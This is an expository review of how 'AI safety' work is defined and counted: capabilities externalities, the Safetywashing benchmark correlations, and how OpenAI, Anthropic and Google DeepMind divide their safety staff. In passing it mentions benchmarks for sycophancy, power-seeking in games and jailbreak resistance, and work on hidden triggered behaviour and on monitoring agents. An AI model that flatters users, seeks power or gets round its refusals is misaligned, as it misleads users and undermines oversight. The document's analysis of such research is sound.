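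They argue against two narrower definitions. The first limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. This would exclude much of the field's central work, since most experiments use present models and apply to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. The second limits the field to the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. This would exclude proposals for regulation and theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

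Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object that under the first definition, only one of two papers reporting similar experiments might count, because it added an argument about future systems. They see this as a way of keeping people out of the field. But their own definition has a similar problem, because if one team ran an experiment to reduce harm and another ran it out of curiosity, only the first team's work might count. Only a test based on content is sure to treat the two alike.

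Their claim that the broad definition would do most to reduce harm is less persuasive. They imagine a research community that adopts it and ranks every project by its expected contribution to reducing harm. Such a community would do well almost by definition, but a real one could adopt the same definition and still choose its projects badly.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed what researchers publish as AI safety. They searched two academic databases in November 2023 for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 papers after excluding any whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, so they selected papers by purpose as well as content. They list InstructGPT as a representative paper on "lack of control enforcement", a category that includes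 systems whose goals don't match human preferences.

The largest of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight categories concerns noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data. The smallest, undesirable behaviour, includes the papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering work on safety. Their method somewhat favours that result, because a search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, and the review left out the online forums where people discuss existential risk most.

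One recurring problem listed under noise and outliers is low classification performance. Making an image classifier more accurate on noisy pictures could therefore count as safety work, provided the paper said that the world needs safe AI.

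## Classifying work by what benchmarks measure

Image classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures nearly always do well on unusual ones too. Work that improves a classifier on ordinary pictures will therefore nearly always improve it on unusual ones, whether or not the people doing it care about safety. Some researchers think such gains should not count as safety progress. They count a project as safety work only if it makes AI systems safer than general gains in capability would have anyway.

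The test requires benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. Anyone with the models can repeat the measurements, which is an advantage over arguing about motives or what would have happened otherwise.

### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain the idea by comparing two models with a baseline, Model A. Model B does better than A on some measure of safety but no better on general capability, while Model C does better on both. They call C's extra capability a *capabilities externality*, after the economists' term for a side effect on other people. A more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes but can do more damage if somebody misuses it or loses control of it, so they conclude that B is a clearer improvement in safety than C.

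They ask researchers to measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. They say a method should improve the balance between the two, and that more cautious researchers should look for methods that leave capability almost unchanged. Their example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those a model learned from. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without making the classifier much more accurate.

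Some researchers say they have to advance capabilities to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build more capable models and then study those. Critics think avoiding every method with a capabilities externality would sacrifice too much, because it would rule out RLHF and much work on reliability while only slightly delaying the adoption of AI. This is a good objection to the cautious version of the rule, but a method can improve the balance between safety and capabilities and still add some capability.

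Hendrycks and Mazeika cite InstructGPT as a case where work on a safety goal advanced capabilities. They argue that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on users' preferences can make it smarter. InstructGPT's results don't fit this argument well. It invented fewer facts than GPT-3 and followed instructions better, but it mostly did no better on standard language tests. On these measures, it looks more like model B than model C. Someone could answer that the language tests didn't measure the capability that mattered, which was doing what a customer asks. The classification then depends on which tests count as measuring "general capability", and people who disagree about InstructGPT will probably disagree about that too.

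They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty (asserting only what one believes). They count improved accuracy as a capability gain and advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. WebGPT would rate poorly as safety work by this standard, since looking things up mainly makes a model more accurate.

### Where the word "safetywashing" comes from

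A few weeks later, *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on LessWrong, introduced that word for presenting a project as better for safety than it is. Scholl modelled it on *greenwashing*, making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. He expected the temptation to safetywash to grow as alignment attracted more money and attention. His example was a new company that wanted to train models to use every software interface in the world, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter remembered hearing the word among people in AI ethics in 2018, so Scholl may have reinvented it.

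Hendrycks replied under the post that researchers who claim to reduce existential risk should attach a questionnaire to their papers. In it, they would explain how their work reduces the risk and give evidence that it does not just advance capabilities. Another commenter compared this to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline. He feared it would increase safetywashing, because almost any paper can claim some remote benefit. A colleague of Hendrycks answered that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to attack.

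A commenter on a later post, *Beware safety washing*, pointed out that the comparison with greenwashing is imperfect. Outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show that a company is doing it wrong.

### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to provide a measurement in *Safetywashing*, a study based on an idea from Hendrycks. They use "safetywashing" more broadly than Scholl did. For them it covers any case where people mistake a technique for safety research although it improves safety no more than it improves other things, even if nobody is deceiving anyone.

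They first made one table of scores for 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and another for 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. Each table had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which covered areas such as school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They then rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate just because its scores were more spread out.

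A method called principal component analysis reduced the 12 columns to one number per model. It finds the weights $v_1, \dots, v_{12}$, with squares adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum

$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\,v_j$$

vary as much as possible from model to model. Here $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $s_i$ is the model's *capabilities score*. When all the benchmarks rise and fall together, this is close to a plain average. The single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. Among chat models, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct had the highest score, 4.85, and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model had the lowest, −7.56.

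Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. They first reversed any benchmark on which a high score meant more danger. If no models are tied, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

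Suppose there are five models and two invented safety benchmarks, P and Q. Rank 1 is the best.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on P | $d^2$ for P | Rank on Q | $d^2$ for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 32 |

$$\rho_P = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9 \qquad\qquad \rho_Q = 1 - \frac{6 \times 32}{5 \times 24} = -0.6$$

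Benchmark P ranks the models in almost the same order as capability does. A developer could probably improve its score on P just by building a more capable model, so a good score is little evidence of special work on safety. On Q, more capable models tend to do worse, so a developer whose capable model scores well has probably done something beyond making it more capable.

However, five models are too few for much confidence. If a benchmark ranked them at random, the correlation would be −0.6 or lower in 21 of the 120 possible orders.

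### The results

Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so 0.9 would be 90%. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average in chat models, and mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
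|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Right answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Not choosing common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good ratings from a model acting as judge | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Right answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
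| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

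"Safetywashing" concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. Scores on the benchmarks correlated with training compute about as strongly as they did with capability. Co-author Dan Hendrycks does not seem to have protected his own work, since he helped create ETHICS, which has one of the highest correlations with capability.

Calibration shows most clearly how a safety measure can turn into a capability measure. Researchers often use the Brier score, an average squared error on which lower is better. For a model that gives each answer a confidence $c$ and is right with probability $p$ when it does so, the score splits into two parts:

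$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p-c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, while another assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the second model is less accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated with MMLU accuracy at 95.5%. A measure that uses only the first part correlated with accuracy at 20.1%.

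Some of the results support distinctions that others draw from the content of research. ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, while the sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI benchmarks test how it tends to behave, which is closer to what it is trying to do. The results also give some support to Ngo's preference for work on worst cases. On RuLES, which tests whether models follow simple rules, the correlation was 41.6% in straightforward cases and 16.1% when the user tried to make the model break a rule.

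Ren and colleagues warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring. For most areas, they list plausible arguments for and against working on them, to show that these arguments settle little. Their best example is robustness to attack, where the same arguments apply to all the benchmarks but the results differ. ANLI, a set of language problems written to fool earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5%, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. They also call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding this research, but correlations alone cannot show this.

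The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. A measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 70%. Eight of the models are Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would. The difference between 80% and −60% is reliable, but the difference between 35% and 50% may be due to chance.

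As Ren and colleagues say, a low correlation also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good. WMDP's correlation is strongly negative because the benchmark rewards ignorance of dangerous subjects, but a test that rewarded ignorance of French history would probably have a strongly negative correlation too.

### From many models to one project

The best-known InstructGPT result is that people preferred its answers. The nearest benchmarks in the study are MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and scores on both correlate fairly closely with capability. But that correlation is across models that differ mainly in size and training data, whereas OpenAI compared InstructGPT with a GPT-3 model of the same size, so size can't explain the preference. The correlation doesn't show whether the training that made people prefer InstructGPT's answers also made the model more capable.

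Ren and colleagues think that a norm of holding the model constant when testing a safety method is too weak, because once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers are under pressure to raise its score by any means, including using a more capable model. Their example is early research on image corruption, which had measures that controlled for capability until later work moved away from them. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design. This is sensible advice for benchmark designers, but the before-and-after measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend are more useful for judging a single finished project.

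Both disputed projects reported TruthfulQA results for answers the models wrote themselves, not for multiple choice. Ren and colleagues also tested written answers. In chat models, the correlation was 72.9% for the score that required answers to be both true and informative, and 32.8% for the score for truth alone. In base models, the corresponding figures were 49.6% and 74.7%. Whether TruthfulQA counts as a safety benchmark therefore depends on the scoring method and the models tested.

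### What a benchmark leaves out

A research programme can use a capability benchmark without being capabilities research. GPQA's creators wanted questions so hard that a person could not check the answers unaided, because researchers need such questions to test scalable oversight. These experiments test whether a judge with help reaches the right answer more often than a judge without it, which a model's own GPQA score does little to show.

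Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations of scalable oversight don't separate safety from capability, and that people increasingly use the term for methods that simply make models better at mathematics. They may be right about much of this work, but their correlations can't show it, because they tested models on the questions and did not test any oversight methods.

The study also leaves out areas with no well-established benchmarks, including research on how models work internally and on finding hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. Much of the research near the bottom right corner of Ngo's grid has no score to correlate, so funders who relied on this test alone could not assess it.

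### Properties that improve anyway

A property can rise with capability and still matter for safety. A model that gives false medical advice does harm even if its successor will do better, and fixing it now prevents that harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count the fix as safety work, since they want people to judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits.

Ren and colleagues don't deny that such properties matter, but they argue that if a benchmark captures something desirable and follows capability closely, larger models will probably improve on it without help. They think safety researchers should put their scarce effort into problems that will persist or get worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post, calls correlations "a good first step" toward identifying those problems. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed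 that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake clever methods that don't.

This is good advice if the improvement comes soon enough and goes far enough, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether it will. If the rate of dangerous advice fell with every increase in capability, from 5% in the least capable models to 1% in the most capable, the correlation would be perfect, but 1% might still be far too high for a system with millions of users. Safety work could then consist of reducing the rate from 1% to 0.01%, even though capability had already brought it down from 5%.

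Ren and colleagues also reject the opposite conclusion, that capabilities research must be good for safety because many safety scores rise with capabilities. More capable models contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so total risk can rise even as most safety scores improve.

### Correlations change

All these figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, which are outdated by 2026 standards. The main analysis used only models with published weights. When Ren and colleagues added OpenAI's GPT-4o to a version of the capability ranking, it was clearly ahead of all the others. They advise measuring the correlations again as training methods change.

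Training can greatly affect the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. Refusal training is a likely reason for the difference, since base models haven't learned to refuse and more capable ones are better at producing what the prompt asks for.

A successful safety technique can make later work on the same problem look like capabilities research. If every developer adopts a technique that works better on more capable models, scores on the safety benchmark will start to rise with capability. Ren and colleagues regard that as a success, after which researchers can move on to other problems. But someone who looked only at the new correlation would conclude that the benchmark had always measured capability, and might give the technique's inventors no credit for safety.

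Something like this may have happened with TruthfulQA. When OpenAI tested WebGPT in 2021, larger versions of GPT-3 were no better than smaller ones at giving answers that were both true and informative. WebGPT's gain on that measure was therefore more than scale alone provided, so it passed the test by the standards of its time. By 2024, more capable chat models usually did better. Training on human feedback may have contributed, but it can't fully explain the change, because capability and scores on the multiple-choice version had a 69.7% correlation even among base models.

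## How laboratories divide their staff

Anyone counting a company's safety staff has to start from the company's own teams and job titles, which managers create to run the company rather than to define safety work. Two laboratories may assign the same task to very different departments, and a laboratory can rename a team without changing anyone's work.

### Research staff and applied staff at OpenAI

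Hilton's August 2022 post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, gives the most detailed public account of how OpenAI divided its staff that year (Hilton, 2022). He sorted the company's researchers, who made up about half of its employees, into capabilities, alignment and policy research, and gave a rough number for each. He called the categories loose because researchers on different teams often worked together.

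A reader asked whether the alignment figure included work such as changing prompts to reduce bias. A company can do this by adding words to a user's request before the model receives it, so that, for example, an image generator asked for a doctor does not always draw a man. Hilton said the figure excluded such work. OpenAI distinguished *research staff*, who did machine-learning or policy research, from *applied staff*, who worked on its commercial activities, and his figures covered only the research staff.

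Bias in a product is a harm, so reducing it is safety work in the broad sense. Hilton's figure is a reasonable estimate of how many people did alignment research, but not of how many worked on safety more broadly.

The division between research and applied staff also doesn't separate commercial work from other work. Hilton listed InstructGPT as alignment research, although it was also a product. An applied engineer who rewrote a prompt in response to its users' complaints would not have appeared in his alignment figure. The two jobs may not differ much in purpose, but they differ in method and in how much they teach other researchers, which is a good reason to count them separately.

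### Practical and scalable alignment

OpenAI further divided its alignment work into two kinds. *Practical alignment* meant making its deployed models as aligned as possible. *Scalable alignment* meant researching how to align models that are beyond human supervision, with methods that might work all the way to AGI. Hilton explained the distinction because some people believed that OpenAI did only practical alignment.

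Hilton's examples of recent alignment research were InstructGPT, WebGPT, a project on models that criticise their own answers and one on summarising whole books. He did not say which kind of alignment research each one was. InstructGPT fits practical alignment best. The other three are closer to scalable alignment because they all concern how people can judge work that is hard to check, although WebGPT could also have become a product. Hilton wrote that the practical and scalable teams worked closely together.

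People who reserve the word "alignment" for methods that keep working beyond human ability would count only the scalable alignment teams. They can't get that number from Hilton's post, which gives one figure for all alignment research. Hilton also thought that each additional researcher did far more good in scalable alignment than in OpenAI's capabilities research.

The word "scalable" does not reliably indicate the same kind of work at other companies. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, used to have an Alignment Team and a Scalable Alignment Team. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours said the Scalable Alignment Team focused on aligning existing state-of-the-art systems, while the Alignment Team made research bets on future ones. That is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's usage. But Google DeepMind's own recruitment notice described the scalable team's task as making highly capable agents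 do what people want even when people have difficulty knowing what that is, which is close to what OpenAI meant. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a team can test methods for future systems on present ones. Still, adding up the two companies' "scalable alignment" staff could easily have combined different kinds of work.

### Hilton's list of useful teams

At the end of his post, Hilton listed the OpenAI teams whose work seemed to him useful for reducing existential risk: Alignment, RL (reinforcement learning), Human Data, Policy Research, Security, Applied Safety, and Trust and Safety. This list doesn't match his three research categories.

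Only two of the seven have a documented classification. The Alignment team did alignment research, and Policy Research was its own category, which included a Governance team that advised the company's leaders on avoiding existential risk. Applied Safety was probably on the applied side, as was Trust and Safety, judging by their names and by Hilton's answer about prompts, but he did not say so.

The other three are harder to place. Better reinforcement learning helps with RLHF and also makes models more capable, so the RL team could have been counted under alignment, under capabilities, or split between them. The Human Data team presumably supplied human judgements to whichever teams needed them. Security work helps prevent the theft of a model, which could do a great deal of harm, but it is not machine-learning research and not obviously a commercial activity.

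Hilton can consistently hold that seven teams help to reduce existential risk and that a much smaller group does alignment research. The list selects teams by the effect of their work, while the figures count people by the kind of research they do. The list is more useful to someone who wants a job that lowers the risk of extinction, provided they trust Hilton's judgement of each team. It is far too broad for comparing how much alignment research laboratories do.

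The list and the categories describe OpenAI as it was in 2022. In the note added in March 2026, Hilton also warns that many of the post's claims are no longer true of the company.

### Renamed and dissolved teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its safety teams often. When a group of employees left to found Anthropic at the end of 2020, OpenAI's main alignment team was called Reflection. All seven of its members at that time had worked on summarising text with human feedback, and four were still at OpenAI in August 2022. The team was later renamed the Alignment team and continued this work with InstructGPT, which applied the same technique more widely.

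Chris Olah, who had led interpretability research at OpenAI, left to help found Anthropic. Several people from his team stayed at OpenAI, but most of them stopped working on interpretability. An outsider who checked only whether they still worked there would have missed the change.

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and by Jan Leike, and promised it a share of the company's computing power. The team was to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, a task OpenAI had earlier called scalable alignment. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

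OpenAI still describes scalable oversight, one of Superalignment's subjects, as a focus in *How we think about safety and alignment*, and says it looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. But Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, found no named successor to Superalignment in 2025. It listed Leike among the people working on safety at Anthropic.

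The people who had set the team's direction were gone, so more than the label changed. A separate team also has a manager who can defend its time and computing power against requests from product teams, while researchers spread across other groups may not have one. It is less clear how much of the research stopped. A list of topics on a company's website is weak evidence, since it can stay the same while the number of people working on a topic falls from thirty to three.

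Arb Research's list of OpenAI's safety teams for 2025 includes an Alignment team and a larger group called Safety Systems. Safety Systems had teams for interpretability, safety oversight, robustness, pretraining safety (safety during a model's initial training), safety research and "trustworthy AI", and a misalignment team was planned. OpenAI also had teams called Preparedness and Model Policy. Interpretability work had mostly stopped in 2020, but by 2025 it had a named team again. The list also includes the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, which advise on the company's decisions, so not every entry is a research team.

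OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. It had created the team in 2024 to help keep the company to its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, rather than to align models, as the name might suggest. Closing the team is little evidence that OpenAI cut its alignment research, but it may still have been a loss for safety if nobody else took over checking whether the company's decisions fit its mission.

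OpenAI now describes safety broadly, as enabling the good effects of AI by reducing the bad ones. It lists misuse by people, misaligned AI, and disruption to society as the bad effects. Its protections include safety training, monitoring of models after release, and information security. It also argues that releasing models step by step helps safety, because the company learns from how people use them and society has time to adapt.

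By this description, the applied staff whom Hilton left out of his figures could be doing safety work. So could much of the company, if releasing a product is a way of learning about safety. The argument has some merit, since OpenAI does learn about misuse from real customers. But a company that earns its money from releases has an obvious interest in believing it, and a category that covers nearly everyone is not much use for comparing companies.

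### Anthropic's three kinds of research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research projects into capabilities, *alignment capabilities* and *alignment science*.

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems better at any sort of task. Anthropic's examples are making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms. The results go into the models that its alignment researchers study. The company said it generally did not publish this work, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI.

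Alignment capabilities research develops new ways of training AI systems to be helpful, honest and harmless. It includes RLHF, debate, bias reduction, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback from another model that follows written principles. Alignment science examines whether systems are really aligned, how well the training methods work, and whether they will still work on more capable models. It includes interpretability and studies of how models generalise from their training data.

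Anthropic compares alignment capabilities to a blue team that builds defences and alignment science to a red team that looks for holes in them. Red-teaming means attacking one's own model to find its faults, and Anthropic lists automated red-teaming under alignment capabilities and red-teaming in general under alignment science. This makes sense if the first supplies examples for training and the second tests the result, but two people who write very similar attacks could be in different categories. Anthropic also puts some of its honesty work on the border between the two.

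InstructGPT would be alignment capabilities research by these definitions. So would WebGPT's use of human feedback, though Anthropic might well have put the browser under capabilities. How work against bias is classified depends heavily on the scheme. Anthropic placed a researcher who developed a new way to reduce bias in one of its two alignment categories, while OpenAI's alignment figure excluded someone who reduced bias by changing prompts. They were counted differently partly because the first developed a training method and the second adjusted a product.

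Anthropic says it finds the division useful because people keep arguing over whether RLHF was "really" safety research. Anthropic believes it was, arguing that Constitutional AI and its work on debate and automated red-teaming would have been impossible without RLHF. More honest and correctable models can also help with alignment research. If alignment research makes models more valuable, other developers have a reason to invest in it.

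People who disagree with Christiano about the effects of RLHF will not accept all of these arguments. The last is the easiest to use against RLHF, because the added commercial value that might attract investment in alignment is also what Habryka blamed for attracting investment in capabilities. Still, having a category for alignment capabilities research is better than having to choose between two labels. Anthropic admits in its definition that such techniques are often economically valuable, so a critic can agree that RLHF belongs in the category and still refuse to count it towards safety.

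Anthropic also says that the relative importance of the two alignment categories depends on how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, better training methods may be the company's most valuable research. If it is hard, the company will depend more on alignment science to show that the methods are failing. Because Anthropic separates the two categories, a sceptic of RLHF could in principle count only alignment science, which Hilton's single alignment figure does not allow.

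### Anthropic's teams and the move of August 2026

The three categories apply to research projects. They don't cover staff who watch for misuse, protect the company's computers or negotiate with governments, and teams are not named after them. A 2026 version of Anthropic's research page lists teams called Alignment, Interpretability, Societal Impacts, Frontier Red Team, Economics, Science and Engineering. The Frontier Red Team tests the full extent of what AI systems can do, and the Science team explores how AI can speed up scientific progress.

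No team on this list is named for capabilities, as one would expect from a company that avoids publishing capabilities research. The list is therefore a poor guide to how Anthropic's staff spend their time. A reader who took it for a staff directory would wrongly conclude that hardly anyone there works on making Claude, the company's model, more capable.

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If they stopped building product features, their work changed whatever their new teams were called, and more clearly than in any of OpenAI's reorganisations. But the move did not add 150 people to alignment research. Security and privacy work protects people from harm, so it is safety work in the broad sense. Reliability work could mean making a model behave more predictably, or it could mean keeping a website from crashing, which is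 ordinary engineering that every software company needs. How much the move adds to safety also depends on whether the engineers stay in their new jobs or return to products after a few months.

### Google DeepMind: severe harms and product safety

Google DeepMind has a separate group for the dangers of very advanced AI, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT). Two of its members, Farquhar and Shah (2026), write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team concentrates on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of the company does. Other teams handle much of the safety of Gemini, the company's main commercial model.

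DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. In February 2024 the company announced an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, which combined existing safety teams with researchers and engineers from generative AI and would include a new AGI safety team, ASAT. ASAT grew out of the earlier Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams, so at least part of what the company presented as new was a continuation. By early 2025 ASAT had two parts. AGI Alignment worked on interpretability and scalable oversight, while Frontier Safety developed the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities and helped carry them out.

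In an early 2025 recruitment post for Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment Team (ASAT), Rohin Shah wanted to compare what Google and an outside funder had spent on technical AGI safety. For Google, he counted only the running costs of the people motivated specifically by AGI safety. He left out teams doing what he called "clearly relevant research", such as robustness and improvements to RLHF. He also left out AI governance, although Allan Dafoe, who led governance work, was one of ASAT's leaders.

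Shah used a version of the purpose test. He excluded a Google engineer improving RLHF for Gemini from his comparison, but classed an Anthropic researcher developing a similar method under alignment capabilities. His rule gives a cautious estimate, which suited his argument that Google's spending compared well, but for other purposes it leaves out a lot.

The boundary has since become less clear. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because those problems took a lot of effort and seemed to be poor analogies for future risks. The team now has an area called Deep Alignment, which works closely with the Gemini teams to get its methods into the finished product. Some of this research concerns *post-training*, the further training, such as RLHF, that turns a text-predicting model into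 a usable assistant.

They give several reasons for the change. Present models may be similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for alignment progress to carry over. Choices made now may also affect how later systems turn out. And if powerful AI comes soon, a near-future Gemini model could be doing the research on its successors, and somebody would need to align it.

The team kept its name but changed its work. Not every improvement to Gemini counts as AGI safety research, though, because the team picks projects that it thinks will generalise to future systems. In their recruitment post of the same month, Farquhar and Shah still say they expect much work on current systems not to carry over to the ones that pose serious risks. This is compatible with how the team picks projects, but an outsider would have trouble telling from the product alone which changes to Gemini came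 from Deep Alignment and which came from a team that wanted fewer complaints.

Frontier Safety has moved in the other direction. When Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, ASAT did much of the related work. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar report, that work was spread across a huge number of teams at Google. To counter misuse, ASAT's interpretability researchers helped deploy *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal activity, in this case for signs of dangerous requests. The team has also worked with Google's security staff to monitor AI agents used inside the company. Counting only ASAT would therefore miss more of the safety work in 2026 than in 2024.

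Job categories don't settle who counts as safety staff. One copy of Google DeepMind's careers page listed a single research job covering both Gemini safety and AGI safety under "Responsibility and Safety", and a director of security engineering under "Engineering". Another copy listed a machine-learning engineer for Gemini safety under "Engineering". A third listed an AI ethics and safety policy researcher and a product manager for the security of AI agents under "Operations". These headings probably reflect the profession the company was hiring for more than the purpose of the job.

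The table compares the three companies on four kinds of work. It uses OpenAI's 2022 division and Anthropic's 2023 categories because the companies' staff explained those most fully. For Google DeepMind, it uses the arrangement as of 2026.

| Kind of work | OpenAI, 2022 | Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Research staff, in the alignment figure, both practical and scalable | Alignment capabilities for new training methods; alignment science for testing and understanding them | ASAT for severe harms from advanced AI; other teams for some related research |
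| Post-training of products | Alignment research in the case of InstructGPT; unknown for routine work on products | Alignment capabilities for new methods such as RLHF; capabilities for general performance; unknown for routine training of Claude | Gemini teams, with help from ASAT's Deep Alignment area |
| Misuse monitoring | Probably applied staff, but not documented | Outside the three research categories | Many teams across Google; ASAT helped to build the probes |
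| Security | Unknown; Hilton called the Security team useful but did not place it | Outside the three research categories | Google's security teams, with ASAT involved in monitoring agents; at least one security job filed under "Engineering" |

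## Counting safety staff

Hilton estimated in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that, in August 2022, OpenAI had about 100 people doing capabilities research, 30 doing alignment research and 15 doing policy research. He wrote that researchers made up around half of the organisation, so a total of 145 researchers implies roughly 290 staff.

The total is plausible, since The Information put the staff at 375 in February 2023, when the company was growing fast. The exact figure depends on what "around half" means. The total in August 2022 was about 320 if researchers were 45% of the staff, and about 265 if they were 55%. Alignment researchers would then be between 9% and 11% of all staff, so this uncertainty has little effect on their share.

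The number of safety staff depends heavily on which projects count as safety work. Habryka, who classed InstructGPT and WebGPT as capabilities research, guessed that OpenAI had about 10 full-time equivalents (FTE) working on safety. Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one FTE.

Neither estimate covers the applied staff on OpenAI's commercial side, and Hilton gave no number for those who worked on safety there. For illustration, the last two rows of this table use an invented figure of 20 such safety staff.

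| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of 145 researchers | Share of about 290 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka's guess | 10 FTE | 7% | 3% |
| Hilton's alignment researchers | 30 people | 21% | 10% |
| Alignment and policy researchers | 45 people | 31% | 16% |
| Alignment researchers and 20 applied staff (invented) | 50 people | does not apply | 17% |
| Alignment and policy researchers and 20 applied staff (invented) | 65 people | does not apply | 22% |

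Depending on the definition, safety staff made up between 7% and 31% of OpenAI's researchers that month. They made up between 3% and 16% of all staff, or up to 22% if the invented figure of 20 applied staff is included. The highest figure in each column includes all 15 policy researchers, although Hilton did not say that every one of them worked on reducing harm. The third column gives no share for the applied staff because they are not among the 145 researchers. Counting 50 applied staff instead of 20 would raise the bottom figure in the last column from 22% to 33%.

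The ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers is even more sensitive to the classification, because moving a disputed person from one group to the other changes both numbers. Hilton's figures give a ratio of a little over three to one. If Habryka's 10 FTE are 10 people and the remaining 20 are counted as capabilities researchers, the ratio becomes twelve to one.

Hilton counted people and Habryka estimated FTE, which may explain part of the gap between their figures of 30 and 10. According to Hilton, Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had recently started to spend half his time on safety, so he would count as one safety researcher or none in a headcount and as half of one in FTE. Some capabilities researchers also looked for ways to help with alignment, which would add a little to an FTE figure but nothing to Hilton's 30. The difference in units could explain the whole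 gap only if Hilton's alignment researchers spent just a third of their time on alignment. That seems unlikely for people whose main job was alignment, so most of the gap probably comes from the classification of InstructGPT and WebGPT.

In a March 2026 note, Hilton warned that many of the post's claims are no longer true and said that he no longer holds many of the opinions in it. He did not mention the staff figures. He still roughly endorses his May 2024 review of how accurate the post was at the time, though his views have become somewhat more negative. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence about the company in 2022, but not in 2026.

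### Counting departures

Counts of departures have the same problem. Hilton cited the seven-person Reflection team to correct the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Three of the seven had left OpenAI by August 2022, but none was working at Anthropic.

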